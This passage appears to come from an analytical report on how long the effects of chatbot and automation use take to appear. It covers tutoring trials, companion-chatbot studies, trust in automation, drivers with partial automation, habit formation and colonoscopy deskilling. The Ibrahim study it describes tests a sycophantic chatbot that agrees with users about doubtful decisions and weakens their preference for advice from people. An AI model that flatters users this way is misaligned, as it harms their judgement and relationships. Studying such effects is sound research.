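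During practice, GPT Base raised scores by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. On a later exam without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the control group, but Bastani and colleagues found essentially no harm in the GPT Tutor group. The students did not choose which chatbot they got, so these results are better evidence than the fraction experiments that giving answers does more damage than giving hints.

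The exam, a withdrawal test that students took without the chatbots, revealed harm that already existed but would otherwise have stayed hidden. Practice scores alone suggested that both chatbots taught mathematics very well. Asking the students would not have revealed the harm either, because those who used AI were too optimistic about how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

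Four lessons is still a short time. A student who does badly in an exam may learn to ask the chatbot for less help, and another may find copying so convenient that she stops trying even without the chatbot. By the end of the school year, either change could matter more than the 17%.

### Three and four weeks of conversation

The longer trials are mostly about companionship and advice, and they measured people several times, so their results can show whether an effect grew.

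Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. Replika had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or how people rated the activity's effect on their relationships. On days 7 and 14, the chatbot users expressed a stronger wish for company and support than the word-game players did (1.95 against 1.46, then 1.94 against 1.49, on a five-point scale), but by day 21 the groups no longer differed significantly.

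If the trial had stopped after two weeks, the researchers would have reported an effect that the third week made doubtful. The effect may have been due to novelty, or to chance, since they compared the groups on five measures at several points. The null results are also weak evidence. With groups of 78 and 77 people, the formula from the worked model gives a smallest reliably detectable difference of about 0.45 SD, more than twice the harm assumed in that model.

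Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported a greater effect on their social lives, usually a good one. This correlation is between two of the users' own opinions, and it also appeared, more weakly, among people who had been playing word games.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. People in three groups discussed personal problems in twelve sessions with a chatbot that either agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. A fourth group had no chatbot. The topics involved doubtful decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where agreement could do harm.

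People generally preferred to take advice from friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale (0.19 SD) in the group with the agreeable chatbot than in the neutral group. The difference appeared early and lasted through all three weeks. The agreeable group also reported being less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 against 5.70 points), though they spent no less time with them. Participants felt increasingly understood by the chatbot from session to session, and this feeling grew faster in the agreeable group, even though the chatbot did not remember earlier conversations.

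These results compare a chatbot that agrees with people to a neutral one, so they don't show how much a neutral chatbot changes people. Ibrahim and colleagues also don't know whether the effects would grow or level off over months.

They also ran a separate experiment with a single conversation, which allows a rough check on what one session can predict. After talking to the agreeable chatbot, people expected that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them (0.18 SD). In the three-week trial, however, the agreeable group felt about as well understood by other people as the neutral group did. These results don't contradict each other, because one measures expectations and the other experience, but the change in expectations after one conversation was not matched by a detectable change in experience within three weeks.

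Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers, some of whom worked at OpenAI, randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Over the four weeks, people became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Because everyone used a chatbot, the researchers could not rule out other causes of these changes, such as holidays or the season.

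The most worrying result is that people who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more by the end of the trial. This is a correlation, because the trial didn't assign how long people talked. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that doesn't account for later events, such as a breakup in the second week, that could make someone both talk more and finish lonelier.

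The comparisons between voice and text are closer to a randomised result. People who used voice finished slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who used text for the same amount of time. But voice made people use the assistant for longer, about 5.6 to 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text. Six minutes a day is typical for voice users, but text users who spend that long are unusually keen, so adjusting for time compares different kinds of people and loses part of the benefit of random assignment.

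The main analysis also compares people's scores in week four with their scores at the start, so it gives little evidence of when a difference arose. The study first measured emotional dependence after a week of use, so the starting score includes any dependence that had formed by then.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how effects change over time. The researchers assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of five versions of a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made the versions by adding a pattern to the model's internal activity, which made it warmer and more eager to form a relationship, or subtracting the pattern, which made it colder and more formal. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or politics.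 In a separate study, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

People rated the warm models as more engaging than the cold ones, but the gap shrank from 11 points on a 100-point scale in the first session to 4 points by the twentieth. It narrowed from both sides, as people tired of the warm models and warmed to the cold ones. A company that chose between them after one conversation would have overestimated the later advantage of warmth by a factor of nearly three.

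Other effects stayed level or grew. People assigned to warm models saw the AI as more of a friend and less of a tool by about 14 points, a difference that was present after the first week and then hardly changed. People who discussed emotional topics were more willing to share personal information than those who discussed politics, by about 4 points in week one and 9 in week four. They also relied on the AI more, by 7 points at first and 10 at the end.

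Sadness at the end of conversations also rose, somewhat faster with the warm models. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. The increase may reflect growing attachment, or a reaction to the end of the study that would have appeared whenever the study ended.

Two effects showed up only in the four-week trial. People who had used warm models were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by almost 6 points, and believed more strongly that AI is really conscious, by about 5. In the single-conversation study, warmth made no significant difference to either. This contrast does not establish that some changes cannot be seen early, because people in the single-conversation study answered a month after their conversation. The conversation may have changed their minds for a few days, which researchers could test by asking some people immediately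 and others later. People also were not assigned at random between the two studies.

Four weeks with a warm model made no detectable difference to wellbeing. People who discussed emotional topics ended with emotional health 0.06 SD worse than those who discussed politics, a difference so small that a trial of this size could easily have missed it. Comparison with the single-conversation study suggests that talking about politics may have helped people a little, while talking about feelings had no effect.

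### Dropout and being watched

In trials that last weeks, some participants drop out. About 15% dropped out of Guingrich and Graziano's trial and 11% out of Kirk and colleagues'. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, nearly 16% of the people assigned to a chatbot did not finish all twelve sessions. Even random dropout makes a trial less precise, and if the people who were worst affected leave, the trial also underestimates the harm. Suppose 15% of the chatbot users leave, and they would have scored 0.5 SD worse than those who stayed. If nobody like them leaves the control group, the trial underestimates the harm by 0.075 SD, which is more than a third of the true harm if that is 0.2 SD.

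Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant difference in dropout between their chatbot groups. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because equal numbers can leave each group for different reasons, such as annoyance with the chatbot in one and lack of time in another, and this can bias the comparison. The potential for bias grows with the length of the trial, so extending a trial to six months would not by itself give a reliable answer about effects at month six.

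Mitchell and colleagues add that people may talk differently when they know researchers are reading their conversations, and that those who agree to take part may not resemble other users. Someone may well avoid telling a chatbot about his marriage if a university keeps the transcript. If people hold back for this reason, such trials underestimate attachment.

Payment also changes what people do. Guingrich and Graziano paid a bonus for using the assigned app on at least five days a week, which they verified with screenshots. Four weeks after the trial, they asked who was still using it. Of those who answered, 22% of the chatbot group said they had continued after the payments ended, compared with 62% of the word-game group. Most of the chatbot users had evidently not formed a lasting habit, and outside a trial many would have stopped sooner. The trial therefore measured the effects of three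 weeks of use on people, some of whom would never have used a chatbot that long.

Participants in these trials also used the chatbots only moderately. In the trials by Guingrich and Graziano, Fang and colleagues, and Kirk and colleagues, a typical participant spent between one and a half and three and a half hours with the chatbot in total. Someone who talks to a companion for four hours a day exceeds that on the first day, so if attachment depends on hours of conversation, these trials provide little evidence about the heaviest users.

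Longer studies exist, but they are small. Guingrich and Graziano describe one by Chandra and colleagues, in which 149 people took part for five weeks. Those assigned to use a chatbot for social and emotional purposes grew more attached to it but not more dependent. Another, by Skjuve and colleagues, followed 28 new users of Replika for twelve weeks with surveys and interviews. Some of them had already had the app for up to eight weeks when they joined the study, so much of their early adaptation happened before the first measurement.

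### Whether ten minutes can replace months

The fraction experiments show that ten minutes with an AI assistant can make people worse at solving fractions without it. Some harm to unaided performance therefore appears almost immediately, so researchers do not always need to wait months to observe it.

But an effect seen after ten minutes does not necessarily grow with repeated use. In the second experiment, people who had used AI scored 6 percentage points lower. If every session lowered scores by another 6 points, someone who started at 77% would be unable to solve any fractions after thirteen sessions. Many people have used chatbots far more often than that and can still do arithmetic. The effect must therefore wear off between sessions, at least in part, or level off with repeated use. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the assistant, and say they do not know whether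 the impairment lasts for hours or days, or whether it accumulates.

Researchers could partly settle this by retesting the same people the next day and again after three months, without AI access in between. If the difference had vanished by the next day, the cause was probably a passing reluctance to work alone, and the experiment would provide little evidence about lost skill. If the difference remained after three months, the AI group had probably missed practice that helped the control group. Researchers could then detect a lasting harm in ten minutes, though perhaps not a serious one, since eleven fraction problems might repair it.

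Testing whether the difference remains after three months would require many more people than the original study. If the difference had halved by then, from 0.20 SD to 0.10, researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group to detect it reliably, and the original study had about 300. With groups of the original size, finding no difference would not show that it had disappeared.

The closest test of whether these effects last is Contractor and Reyes's second session, which shows that an effect of half an hour with AI can last a week. But that effect was a benefit, in a different kind of task. Liu and colleagues report no follow-up of their own participants, so these experiments don't show whether the greater tendency to give up outlasts the session. They do mention a 2025 trial by André Barcaui that found lasting harm to students' performance after coursework with AI.

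Even a perfect follow-up of one session would not show how months of use change people. To study that, researchers could assign some people to use an assistant regularly for six months and others to go without it. At the end, both groups would take an unaided test in the morning, before using any AI that day, then spend ten minutes with the assistant and take another test. The first test would show whether six months of use had caused a lasting loss, and the second whether experienced users react more strongly than newcomers to the same ten minutes. If both groups did equally well on both tests, the months of use would have added nothing to the immediate effect. If the experienced users did worse, the months of use would have had an effect that no ten-minute experiment could have measured.

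Over those months, the way people use the assistant may change more than the effect of each kind of use. Suppose asking for explanations raises unaided performance by 0.3 SD and asking for answers lowers it by the same amount. If 80% of people ask for explanations, the average effect is a benefit of 0.18 SD. If only 30% still do a year later, the average effect is a harm of 0.12 SD, even though each kind of use has the same effect as before.

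Short experiments can measure both effects in this example if researchers assign people to each kind of help, as Bastani and colleagues did. A company could then use its logs to track how users shift from asking for explanations to asking for answers, and calculate when the average effect would become harmful, without testing anyone for a year. This would shorten the growth period and the detection lag. The company would still have to wait for users to make that shift, and it would miss any harm that depends on something other than what people ask for.

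## How long trust and habits take to settle

The larger chatbot trials lasted at most four weeks, and some participants were still changing when the trials ended. Psychologists studied older automation, such as autopilots and cars that partly steer themselves, long before chatbots existed, and their research is a useful starting point for learning how long such changes take.

### Learning from failures that seldom happen

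*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews the research up to that time. It defines trust as the attitude that something will help a person achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the act of using the system. A person can trust a system without relying on it, for instance when they have no time to switch it on.

A new user has no record to judge by, so his trust at first depends largely on what he has heard the system is for. Experience then changes it gradually. In experiments with automatic controllers, a fault reduced operators' trust most at once, then by exponentially smaller amounts for a while. Trust therefore has a time constant, like the harm in the worked model. Equations of this kind accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in how much operators relied on the automation. Trust recovered gradually after a temporary fault.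 If the fault persisted, trust fell until the operators understood it and found a way to work around it.

People can learn this way only from failures they notice, and a good system rarely fails. Suppose a chatbot gives one wrong answer in 200, at random, and someone asks it ten questions a day. The first wrong answer comes after 20 days on average. Half of such users get one within 14 days, but 37% have not had one after 20 days, and 10% have not after 46.

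A user who has seen 200 correct answers in a row may also overestimate how well he knows the chatbot's error rate. A chatbot that gets 1.5% of its answers wrong would produce such a run about one time in twenty. To estimate the error rate to within about half its true value, he would need to see about fifteen errors, which takes ten months.

These figures assume that he recognises every wrong answer. If he recognises one in four, the average time until he first notices one increases from 20 days to 80. Even professionals can miss a failure for a long time. Lee and See mention the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. A wrong answer about tax law may have no visible result for years.

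Trust also affects how many failures people notice. Lee and See note that people may check a trusted system less often, so their trust can keep growing even if it sometimes fails. In the chatbot example, someone who checks every answer finds an error every 20 days on average. If he checks only one answer in ten, he finds an error every 200 days on average, and the chatbot seems to have improved. A long run of success can lead people to over-rely on a system and so miss the errors that would correct their trust.

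Distrust can also sustain itself, because someone who stops using a system doesn't see it improve. Lee and See report that people trusted and used automation less if it was unreliable at first, even after it became more reliable. Two people who start with slightly different levels of trust may therefore end up far apart, one using the system for everything and the other not at all. If a study averaged their trust, the average could stay constant while each person's trust changed a great deal.

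Checking an AI's answers less often can be reasonable. If one answer in 200 is wrong and each wrong answer wastes an hour, errors waste an average of 18 seconds per answer, so a one-minute check isn't worthwhile. The same habit is dangerous when the question is about a child's medicine, or when a new version of the AI makes more errors than the one the user was used to. To know whether reduced checking is harmful, researchers have to measure how much harm the missed errors cause as well as how often people check.

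### Complacency in experiments

Experimenters can produce failures themselves instead of waiting 20 days for one. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people watch an automated system for failures. When this was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the system was. But Lee and See explain that when people had other tasks as well, highly reliable automation could lead them to trust it too much and miss its failures.

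Researchers repeated the experiment with highly experienced pilots, and again with infrequent faults, and got the same result. This suggests that neither the participants' inexperience nor an unrealistically high failure rate explains it.

Lee and See describe another experiment, in a flight simulation, that suggests some complacency comes and goes quickly. Researchers returned an automated monitoring task to some participants for ten minutes. When the task was automated again, these participants detected failures substantially better than those who had never taken over. If ten minutes can restore attention, at least part of the problem is how people divide their attention at the time, and researchers can study that part without following anyone for months.

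When an AI company tests how well people catch an assistant's errors, the other tasks they have to do may matter more than the length of the test. People who only have to check the assistant's drafts may find nearly all the errors. An employee who also has to answer the phone may miss many of the same errors on the first day.

### A month with a car that steers

Field studies of drivers can show what changes over weeks of ordinary driving. Partial automation controls a car's speed and keeps it in its lane, but the driver must still watch the road and be ready to take over. In Reagan, Teoh and colleagues' *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), cameras recorded ten volunteers driving a Volvo with such a system, Pilot Assist. The longer they used it, the more likely they were to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone.

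The size of the change is less certain. After announcing the results, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which did the study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found errors in how it had coded the video. According to the correction at the top of IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month with Pilot Assist as at the start.

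That figure seems to belong to a different comparison. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) analysed a later version of the same data in *Rinse and repeat*. They found that the odds of driving with both hands off in the second fortnight were 17 times as high with Pilot Assist as without it. The odds were just under 10 times as high as in the first fortnight of Pilot Assist, with a plausible range of 3 to 33. Both ratios sound more alarming than the underlying change, from 0.5% of the time to 6.2%.

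Reagan and colleagues also added two groups of drivers, for a total of 29. The table shows the share of time drivers spent doing something distracting with their eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or grooming. The last column gives the average amount of Pilot Assist driving recorded per person. Each cell gives the figure for the first fortnight, then the second.

| Group | Distracted, without automation | Distracted, with Pilot Assist | Minutes of Pilot Assist per driver |
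|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1%, then 16.8% | 5.7%, then 18.8% | 10, then 6 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8%, then 9.6% | 7.4%, then 24.7% | 14, then 4 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2%, then 18.7% | 31.8%, then 33.7% | 120, then 53 |

In the first two weeks, groups A and B were distracted less often with Pilot Assist than without it, perhaps because they did not yet trust it. Researchers running a two-week trial might have concluded that the system makes drivers more attentive, although the overall difference was not statistically significant. When the groups used it in the second two weeks, they were distracted more than three times as often as before.

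But the data from these two groups are very limited. The researchers analysed only driving on motorways and similar roads, and the 24.7% for group B comes from about 36 minutes of driving by the whole group. A single driver who ate lunch while driving could have changed that figure noticeably. Some drivers also tried the system cautiously and then stopped using it. Their leaving would make the average user less careful even if nobody's behaviour changed, so it may explain part of the increase.

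People can adapt within a month, as these drivers did, but measuring whether their adaptation caused crashes would take far more driving.

### Hours of use or days on the calendar

Drivers in group C were distracted for about a third of the time they used Pilot Assist, from the first two weeks on. They also used it much more than groups A and B did, at first for about nine minutes a day. At that rate, they would need two days to reach the 16 to 18 minutes that drivers in the other groups accumulated in the whole month. If drivers relax after a certain amount of use, those in group C may have done so within days, too soon for a two-week average to show any change.

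The published version of the study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), suggests a similar explanation. Drivers in group C may have become distracted sooner because they spent a lot of time on roads where the system works well. If so, researchers could observe adaptation sooner by asking people to drive for several hours a day.

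However, the groups differed in other ways. Group C drove after two software updates, the first of which kept the steering support on in places where it used to switch off. Group C's training emphasised the system's benefits, while the other groups heard about its limitations. The researchers had also recruited group C differently, based on how many miles the drivers drove on highways. Group C held a phone for 9% of all driving time, compared with 2% in group A and 1% in group B. Drivers who used their phones this much may not have needed any time to adapt.

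A randomised trial could separate the effect of hours of use from the effect of days elapsed. Some newcomers would use the system for two hours on a single day, and others for ten minutes on each of twelve days. If both groups were equally distracted at the end, the amount of use would explain the change. If the second group was more distracted, the number of days would matter too, and longer sessions could not replace all of the wait.

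### Learning to satisfy the alarm

People also adapt to the safeguards meant to keep them attentive. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, the car monitored drivers' attention only by detecting slight turns of the steering wheel. If it detected none, it showed a silent reminder, then sounded increasingly urgent alarms, and finally slowed down and locked the driver out of the system for the rest of the trip.

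| Week | First reminders only, per 1,000 miles | Escalated alerts, per 1,000 miles | Average length of first reminder, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 3.45 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 3.08 |

The drivers quickly learned to end the reminders sooner. Their average length fell by almost half a second in the second week and then hardly changed. The number of reminders took longer to settle. It rose by 8% in the second week, which could have been chance, and was 25% above its initial level in the third week and 26% above it in the fourth. One more week at the same level would have been better evidence that it had stopped rising.

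Over time, the drivers looked away from the road more and had both hands off the wheel more in the seconds around each reminder. They had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of the alerts in the first week and 43% in the fourth. They also took their hands off again about a second sooner after a reminder ended. Counting only the serious alerts, which fell by 64%, would have suggested that the drivers were becoming more careful.

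IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) acknowledges that the effect on safety is hard to measure. Longer lapses of attention are more dangerous, but short ones may become so frequent that the moments of attention between them add little safety. The sample was also small, and one driver caused 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the study is better evidence that people can learn to manage an alarm in a few weeks than of how many will.

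The insurer's deliberately wrong drafts could fail in the same way. If they all concern flood damage, employees may learn to check the drafts about floods and send out the rest unread. Their scores would improve while more real errors reached customers. The insurer would have to vary the planted errors and keep auditing ordinary drafts.

### How long a habit takes

Trust changes with what people learn about a system, but a habit can grow even when they learn nothing new. In a field study, Lally and colleagues (2010) asked volunteers to repeat an act of their choice, such as drinking a glass of water, once a day in the same situation, and to rate regularly how automatic it felt. The ratings typically rose quickly at first and then levelled off, which took from weeks to many months. Singh and colleagues (2024) pooled studies of health habits and found that these habits usually take months to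 form, though the time varies greatly between people.

The average time people take to form a habit is a poor guide to when a study can stop. By the time the typical person has formed the habit, some people will have had it for months and others will barely have started. If the harm falls mainly on those with the strongest habits, it may appear early in a few people and keep appearing in others long after that average time has passed.

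When everyone repeats an act once a day, researchers can't tell whether forming a habit depends on the number of repetitions or the number of days. A study by Anastasia Buyalskaya and colleagues (2023) offers a clue because it covers two acts that people repeat at very different rates. Using records of real behaviour, they found that gym habits typically took months to form, while hospital workers' handwashing habits formed in weeks.

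This is what one would expect if repetitions matter, but they are probably not the whole explanation. Suppose a nurse who washes her hands 20 times a shift, five shifts a week, forms the habit in three weeks, after 300 repetitions. Someone who goes to the gym three times a week and forms the habit in four months needs only about 50. If only repetitions counted, handwashing would take six times as many as going to the gym, even though it is easier. The number of days may therefore matter too, but gyms and hospitals differ in so many ways that the comparison can't settle it.

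If habits depend on both repetition and elapsed time, a student who opens a chatbot thirty times a day will form the habit sooner than one who opens it once a day, but not thirty times sooner. Researchers could test this by having people use an assistant for the same number of tasks over either one week or six. They would then need to check whether people still used it after a break, because someone who has just used it all week may turn to it only because it is fresh in her mind.

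Some habits depend on situations that researchers can't bring about more often. A person who asks a chatbot for help with his tax return does so only once a year. An experimenter could give him ten invented returns in a week, but that person might learn to use the chatbot only for the experimenter's tasks.

### A year with AI companions

Long field studies of people who use language models are harder to find than those of drivers. *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for a research workshop, lists some of the reasons. Participants are hard to recruit and keep, and the software may break or change during the study. It also says that early excitement about a tool can distort people's first impressions of it, and that longer studies can capture the uses people invent for it later.

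One of the longest such studies, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues' *Living with AI Companions* (2026), surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters. A year later (362.5 days on average), 439 of them answered a second survey. The researchers asked how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they used them for companionship, and how much they disclosed about themselves.

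People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so a year later (a standardised coefficient of 0.43, where 1 would mean that a one-standard-deviation difference between people persisted in full). This could equally reflect habit or a stable reason for use, such as loneliness or an interest in fiction. About a quarter of those who returned for the follow-up, 108 people, had stopped using the chatbots. Among the 331 who continued, the number whose descriptions of their relationship with the chatbots suggested companionship rose from 173 to 217. Some users therefore still seemed to be changing long after they first tried the product.

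Zhang and colleagues found that intensive use at the start predicted intensive use a year later, and that this later use was associated with lower well-being. The link through continued use was very small. Someone whose initial intensity of use was one standard deviation above average would be expected to have well-being 0.03 standard deviations lower through continued use, and the corresponding figure for both companionship and self-disclosure was 0.02. Initial use had no significant direct association with later well-being. By the formula from the worked model, a randomised trial would need about 17,000 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of 0.03 standard deviations.

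The study spans a year, but it is weak evidence about whether chatbot use or lower well-being came first, because the second survey measured both at the same time. Zhang and colleagues accounted for well-being at the start, but, as in the trial by Fang and colleagues, this does not rule out later events, such as losing a job, that make someone both unhappier and keener to talk to a chatbot.

The same problem affects the researchers' proposed explanation, that chatbots replace time with other people. Heavier users did spend less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. But the researchers asked about time with others only in the second survey, so they don't know whether heavier users had cut back on it or had always spent less.

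Nearly 63% of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the website where the researchers had recruited them. At the start, those who returned had used the chatbots less intensively and had lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for such differences statistically, but they acknowledge that this can't remove bias from differences they did not measure.

The study also cannot show how long harm takes to appear. Participants had to have used Character.AI for more than a month to join, and half had used it for more than a year. Any harm that appears in the first weeks of use would already have been present at the first survey. Harm that began after that survey could have started at any time in the year before the second. To measure the delay, researchers would have to recruit people before they first use a companion chatbot and survey them every month, including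 those who stop using it.

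## Skill loss among people who work with automation

Zhang and colleagues had no record of how their participants felt before they first used a companion chatbot. Many employers, however, measured how well their staff worked before automation. Researchers can compare the same people before and after, so lost skill should be easier to observe than changes in trust or habit. Yet in the best-known cases, people had worked with automation for three months to more than ten years before anyone tested them without it.

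### How a skill fades

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled 189 results from 53 articles about people who had learned a task and then stopped doing it. They had lost almost nothing immediately after training (0.01 standard deviations), but after more than a year without practice they had lost 1.4 standard deviations, enough to take an average performer to about the 8th percentile. Some losses appear much sooner. In a 1948 experiment described in MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, people had become significantly worse at tasks combining perception and movement after 7 days, and also after 28.

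Skills fade at different rates. Arthur and colleagues found that people kept physical skills better than cognitive ones and lost less on tasks that reward speed than on those that reward accuracy. Another meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found greater losses in tasks that demand more thought and in closed-loop tasks, which consist of separate steps with a definite end.

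Feedback may be part of the reason some skills last longer without practice than others. Someone who has not ridden a bicycle for years feels at once when it tips, and corrects it. Someone restarting a boiler after two years has to remember which valve to open next, because opening one gives no cue to the next. A judgement, such as whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour, may bring no feedback at all, and a doctor who misses the tumour may not find out for years.

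These averages are a rough guide to how automation affects skills. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a much larger meta-analysis of skills that involve movement, notes that earlier reviews relied on a modest number of studies, most covering short intervals. The research also concerns people who stopped doing a task altogether, whereas a professional who works with automation may have decades of practice and still do part of the task every day.

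Automation can hide the loss of skill while it is working. Suppose a doctor finds 80% of the growths in her patients' bowels, an AI system finds 90%, and their misses are independent. Together they find 98%. If her own rate falls to 60%, together they still find 96%, and a hospital that records only the joint result could easily mistake the difference for chance. But when the AI is out of order, she now misses 40% of growths, twice as many as before.

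### Colonoscopy in Poland

Real doctors may have gone through something similar. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a flexible camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. The centres were taking part in a trial in which the date determined whether the system was on, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

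In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. In the three months after, they found an adenoma in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without AI, or 22.4%. The rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. After the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before the AI arrived.

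The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before (0.063 against 0.062), and eight cancers instead of six. They may therefore have missed mainly the less dangerous growths, but advanced ones were too rare for the study to rule out a decline in finding those too.

Disuse is an unlikely explanation, because the doctors did nearly half of their examinations in the second period without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to such a system become less motivated and less focused when they have to decide without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the image while an AI was marking growths. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* includes comments from Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who also doubts that doctors with 27 years of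 experience could lose a skill within three months. He thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

In a letter in the same journal, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe this more favourably, as "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and attend to something else, such as deciding which growths matter. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

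### Whether the AI caused the fall

The study compares periods before and after the centres introduced AI, but other things also changed between them. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, and the centres used the free appointments to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Osmani suggests that the heavier workload may have tired the doctors or left them less time.

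This objection is weaker than the numbers make it look. The study did not count screening examinations, so part of the increase only replaced work that had stopped. The doctors may therefore not have been much busier overall.

The change in patients is harder to rule out. People from further down a waiting list may have had fewer adenomas. The patients in the second period were slightly younger, which lowers the expected rate, but more of them were men, which raises it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but used only two age groups, under 60 and over. They also did not know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

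Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which can strongly affect what they find. She also finds it unclear whether the patients examined without AI in the second period were chosen at random.

In the examinations with AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of patients. Earlier randomised trials had found that AI raises the rate by about 8 percentage points, so the same doctors would have been expected to find one in about 36% of similar patients. The rate could have been low both with and without AI because the patients had fewer adenomas or because the doctors had become less attentive in general.

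If the doctors did become less attentive, a trial that starts after they have adapted can make harm look like benefit. Someone who saw only the second period would conclude that AI raises detection from 22.4% to 25.3%. But detection with AI was still lower than in the first period, although that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overestimated the benefit of AI in this way. Zhou replies that one would have to know whether the doctors working without AI in each trial had used it before.

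The fall was also uneven. It was 12.1 and 8.4 percentage points at the two centres with the highest initial rates, and 3.8 and 0.8 at the others. A centre that has an unusually good three months will usually do worse in the next three even if nothing has changed, and the researchers acknowledge that this may explain part of the result. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be chance. With so few doctors, changes in two or three of them could account for much of the difference.

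Even if the AI caused the whole fall, the study cannot show when it began. An immediate drop of 6 points would give the same three-month average as a drop that grew steadily from zero to 12 points. The researchers excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived, to let the doctors get used to it, but those examinations would have revealed an immediate effect. Monthly figures would not help much, because with about 216 unaided examinations a month, researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more between months. And because the screening programme stopped within weeks of the AI's arrival, the timing of a fall would reveal little about which of the two caused it.

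### Later studies in Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial followed doctors for longer and then took the AI away completely. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,013 examinations by 13 doctors, who worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian trial counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth of any type) at least 5 mm across, whereas the Polish study looked at adenomas.

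| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last columns in either Norwegian group. They point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did their unaided examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The effect may therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI. Among the experienced Norwegian doctors, the average examination in the last phase took place about four months after the average one with AI, which would have left them time to recover.

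But the two studies' results may also differ because they counted different things. If doctors who are used to AI overlook mainly tiny adenomas, the Norwegian measure would not show the change. The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a real decline. Its results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a fall of about 5 percentage points.

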